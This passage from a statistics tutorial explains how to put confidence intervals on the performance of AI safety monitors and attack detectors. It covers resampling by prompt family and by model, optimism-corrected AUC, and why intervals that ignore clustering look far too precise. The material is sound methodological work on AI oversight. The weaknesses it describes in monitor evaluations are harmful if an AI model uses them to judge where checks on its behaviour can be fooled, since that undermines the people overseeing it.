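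A hierarchical model can give a narrower interval, but with five clusters much of the extra precision comes from the prior. The team should state its prior for the differences between clusters and repeat the analysis with a wider one. If the conclusion changes, the data are not sufficient to support it.

With three language models, it is usually better to make no claim about other models. Didenko and colleagues take this approach with a panel of 20 models, which they do not treat as a random sample. They use the benchmark's 225 scenarios as the clusters. Likewise, a team can estimate how a monitor will perform on new prompt families for three named models by resampling only the families.

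### Items that belong to two groupings

Suppose the 25 transcripts from each template came from five language models, five from each. Every transcript then belongs to one of 40 families and to one of five models. Statisticians call these groupings crossed because every model answered prompts from every family. If each red team had written its own templates, the families would instead be nested within teams, and drawing whole teams would also keep each family together.

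When the team resamples only families, every resample contains all five models in equal proportions, so the results don't show how the score would change with five other models. Similarly, resampling only models doesn't show how the score would change with other families.

*The pigeonhole bootstrap* (Owen, 2007) resamples both groupings at once. For the team's data it works like this:

1. Draw 40 family names with replacement.
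2. Separately, draw five model names with replacement.
3. For every pair of a drawn family and a drawn model, copy in the five transcripts that belong to both.

*Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018) gives an example with people responding to words. If a resample includes one person twice and one word three times, each row for that pair appears six times, so five rows become 30. In a large table, any one resample includes only about 40% of the person-word pairs. With 40 families and five models, it includes 43% of the family-model pairs.

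The method is approximate for crossed groupings. *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (Owen and Eckles, 2011) cites a proof by McCullagh that no bootstrap gives exactly the right variance for such data. McCullagh also showed that drawing rows and columns independently slightly overestimates the variance. Owen extended that result to tables in which many combinations are missing and some groups are noisier than others.

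Two cases for the team's 1,000 transcripts show where the excess comes from. In the "Clustered" column, 10% of the variance in harm scores lies between families, 5% lies between models, and the rest is unrelated to either. In the "Unclustered" column, families and models make no difference. The entries are the expected variance of the average score, in thousandths of the total variance. (These are calculations, not published results.)

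| | Clustered | Unclustered |
|---|---|---|
| True variance with new families and new models | 13.4 | 1.0 |
| Drawing single transcripts | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Drawing families | 3.3 | 1.0 |
| Drawing models | 8.7 | 0.8 |
| Drawing both | 12.6 | 2.6 |

With clustering, resampling only families gives a standard error about half as large as it should be, while resampling both families and models gives one close to the correct value. Without clustering, resampling both makes the variance 2.6 times too large, because the transcripts' own noise enters through the family draws, the model draws and their combination. The same excess is present with clustering, but with only five models the bootstrap understates the variance between models by a fifth, which more than offsets the excess. A team with few models therefore can't assume that resampling both is conservative.

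For the overall-average monitor, doubling the entries gives the true optimism in squared error and each bootstrap's estimate of it. The published results concern the variance of a mean, so they don't cover monitors that learn more than an average.

Cross-validation can also handle both groupings. The team fits a monitor to the 780 transcripts from 39 families and four models, scores it on the five transcripts from the remaining family and model, and repeats this for all 200 combinations. No held-out transcript then shares a family or model with the transcripts used for fitting. However, each fit uses only 78% of the transcripts.

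### Two targets for an interval

A corrected AUC of 0.88 needs a confidence interval, and the right interval depends on which AUC it is meant to cover. The team will deploy one monitor, so it probably wants that monitor's AUC on new transcripts. A researcher comparing methods may instead want the average AUC of monitors that the same procedure would produce from different sets of 1,000 transcripts.

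Takano, Nishida and colleagues show in *Estimand-specific bootstrap confidence intervals after optimism correction for prediction models* that the true performance of the fitted monitor and the average performance over all possible monitors can need different intervals. If the team was lucky with its transcripts and fitted an unusually good monitor, that luck raises both the estimate and the monitor's true performance, so it largely cancels out of the error. It does not cancel when the target is the average, because the average does not depend on which transcripts the team collected.

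### Location-shifted and two-stage intervals

Medical papers often correct the C-statistic for optimism but report a confidence interval for the uncorrected one. In *Confidence intervals of prediction accuracy measures for multivariable prediction models*, Noma, Shinozaki and colleagues (2020) proposed two ways to compute an interval for the corrected statistic. Both also work with the .632 and .632+ estimators.

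The location-shifted interval reuses the resamples from the correction. The analyst takes the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the refitted models' scores on their own resamples, then subtracts the estimated optimism from both. If the percentiles are 0.88 and 0.95 and the optimism is 0.03, the interval runs from 0.85 to 0.92. Location-shifted intervals can be too narrow because they don't account for uncertainty in the optimism estimate.

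The two-stage interval lets the optimism estimate vary between resamples. The analyst treats each resample as a new data set, runs the full optimism correction on it, and takes percentiles of the corrected scores. Noma and colleagues point out that 2,000 resamples at each stage would require four million fits. These would take about 11 hours at a hundredth of a second per fit.

Their simulations showed good coverage for both methods. However, Takano and colleagues prove that both reproduce the variation for the average over all possible monitors, not for the fitted monitor that a team would deploy.

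### Intervals for the fitted monitor

Takano and colleagues recommend two other intervals for that monitor. The optimism error bootstrap needs no extra fits. In the notation of Harrell's algorithm, each resample gives one value,

$$D_b = \theta_{app} - \left(\theta_{b,boot} - \theta_{b,orig}\right),$$

and the interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of these values. The difference in brackets is the one that Harrell's correction averages. If the deployed monitor's own optimism could plausibly be any of these differences, subtracting each one from its apparent score gives plausible values for its true performance. The four made-up resamples at the start give 0.86, 0.89, 0.92 and 0.85, which average to the corrected 0.88.

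The nested error bootstrap also accounts for how the optimism estimate would vary from one data set to another. It runs an inner bootstrap inside each resample, uses it to correct the refitted monitor's apparent score, and compares the result with that monitor's score on the original data. Takano and colleagues used 1,000 outer resamples with 100 inner ones each, so the inner bootstrap alone took 100,000 fits.

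They compared the methods on the same 2,188 heart-attack patients that Iba and colleagues had used. For the logistic regression with 17 predictors, the corrected AUC was 0.811 and the corrected calibration slope was 0.901. The 95% intervals were:

| Method | AUC | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|
| Location-shifted | 0.785 to 0.856 | 0.901 to 0.901 |
| Two-stage | 0.783 to 0.856 | 0.877 to 0.924 |
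| Optimism error | 0.777 to 0.845 | 0.763 to 1.053 |
| Nested error | 0.776 to 0.848 | 0.755 to 1.053 |

For AUC, the location-shifted interval is a little too high. Models refitted to resamples overfit more than the original model, so their apparent scores tend to be higher, and subtracting the optimism once does not remove this excess.

The intervals for the calibration slope differ much more. An unpenalised logistic regression always has a slope of exactly 1 on the data used to fit it, so the apparent slope never varies between resamples and the location-shifted interval has zero width. The two-stage interval excludes the ideal value of 1, which would wrongly suggest that the model's predictions are certainly too extreme.

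Takano and colleagues then ran 70 simulated scenarios with 1,000 data sets each and measured every model's true performance on 200,000 further observations. For AUC, the nested interval came closest to 95% coverage when there were few events per variable, and the methods differed little when there were many. For calibration, the methods differed even with many events per variable. In the synthetic scenarios with 40 events per variable, the nested interval contained the true calibration slope or intercept 93.3% to 95.5% of the time, and the optimism error interval 89.9% to 95.3%. The two-stage interval contained it about 15% to 20% of the time, and the location-shifted interval almost never did.

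The optimism error bootstrap is convenient because it uses numbers that the team already has, but its intervals are too narrow when data are scarce. In the baseline synthetic scenario, its interval for AUC was 84% as wide as the nested one at five events per variable, 90% at ten and 97% at 40. A probe with thousands of inputs has far fewer events per variable than these. The theory also covers only unpenalised logistic regression with a fixed number of predictors, which excludes most probes.

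### Replacing items with clusters

All four intervals assume independent observations. The obvious extension is to draw whole families wherever the algorithms draw single items. This extension may well work for a simple monitor and many families, but none of these papers tests it.

The nested version is the most doubtful. Its inner bootstrap draws families from a resample that already lacks 14 or 15 of the 40, so an inner resample contains only about 19 different families on average. With five red teams instead of 40 families, it would contain fewer than three different teams on average.

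An interval also can't fix a biased correction. For the monitor that relied entirely on recognising prompt families, the optimism error values would average to the cluster bootstrap's estimate of 0.797, well below the true squared error of 1.008. To check this with the direct test proposed earlier, the researchers would only need to save the difference for each resample and count how often the interval contains the measured performance on the remaining families.

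### An interval from 105,034 prompts

Fomin's study of attack detectors shows how misleading an interval can be when it ignores clusters. The AUC on left-out datasets was 0.912, with a 95% interval of 0.911 to 0.915. Fomin computed the interval with DeLong's method, the standard formula for AUC intervals, which treats all 105,034 prompts as independent and the fitted probes as fixed.

The interval measures only how much the AUC would vary if someone drew new prompts from the same 17 datasets and scored them with the same probes. It gives almost no information about performance on an 18th dataset, even though the reason for leaving whole datasets out was to estimate performance on new ones.

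Most of the datasets contain only one label, so they have no AUC of their own, but Fomin also reports the accuracy on each. It ranges from 42.8% on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, to 99.6% on a set of ordinary instructions. Over all prompts the accuracy is 81.8%, and treating the prompts as independent would give an interval of about ±0.2 percentage points. If each dataset counts as one observation, the average is 80.6% and the interval is about ±8.4 points, roughly 36 times as wide. (Both intervals are calculations from Fomin's figures.)

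Even the wider interval is only a rough guide, because the 17 datasets are not a random sample and any two of the 17 probes share most of their training data. It is also an interval for the average accuracy across datasets, and accuracy on a single new dataset could be much lower. If the new dataset were drawn at random from the same population, the chance of an accuracy below 42.8% would be about one in 18.
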